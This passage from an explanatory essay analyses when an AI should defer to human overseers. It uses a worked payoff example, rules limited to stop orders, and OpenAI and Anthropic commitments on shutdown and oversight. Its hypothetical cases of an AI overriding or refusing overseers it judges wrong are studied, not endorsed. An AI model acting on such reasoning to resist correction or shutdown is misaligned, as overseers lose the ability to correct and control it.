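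A fixed rule makes the AI defer even when it knows that the overseer is usually wrong. In the example, if q were 0.2, the AI would get 4 less each time it deferred than if it acted alone. Whether the rule is still worth having depends on how common such overseers are and how well the AI can recognise them. Suppose 90% of overseers have a q of 0.9 and 10% have a q of 0.2. On average, an AI that always deferred would get 4.3, one that always acted alone would get 2, and one that judged every overseer correctly would get 4.7. If the AI recognised all the bad overseers but also refused to defer to more than about 15% of the good ones, it would do worse than the fixed rule. If more than 43% of overseers were bad, always deferring would be worse than always acting alone.

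Designers can reduce the loss by applying the rule only to orders to stop. The AI must then accept a veto, but it can still refuse to go ahead when the person approves something the AI thinks is harmful. If it knows that q is 0.2, it will turn down every approved action, because most of those are bad. It then achieves nothing, which is 2 worse than acting alone, but following both approvals and vetoes would be 4 worse.

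*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the requirement in another way, by limiting it to specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may depend on the circumstances. It also allows an AI to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. But if the AI decides whether the specified circumstances apply, its obedience can again depend on its own judgment.

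OpenAI added a rule of this kind in October 2026 to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the rule is at the document's highest level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. It requires the model to cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or shut it down. The stated reason is that the model can be wrong even when it is confident, so its judgment doesn't take priority over their legitimate decisions. The model may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, and it should raise disagreements through legitimate channels.

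Such a rule still requires the model to work out who has authority, but that is often easier than estimating competence. A car could ignore the toddler because the toddler isn't an authorised driver, without estimating how well a three-year-old judges traffic.

The Model Spec takes a similar approach to ordinary requests. It warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. These are goals for training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

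In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. This commitment is narrower than obeying every order, since a model can refuse a task without resisting the people who want to stop it. Mills also reports that some Anthropic employees think people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

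Amodei has also given a reason for human control that doesn't depend on people being right. He has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In his reply to Mills's report, which Castro (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. In the worked example, this would mean giving the person's right to decide a value of its own. If that value were more than 4, deferring would be better even with a q of 0.2. People could still delegate particular tasks to a system that does them better. For example, a passenger might let a car drive because it drives better than they do, but still want a stop button that the car can't disable.
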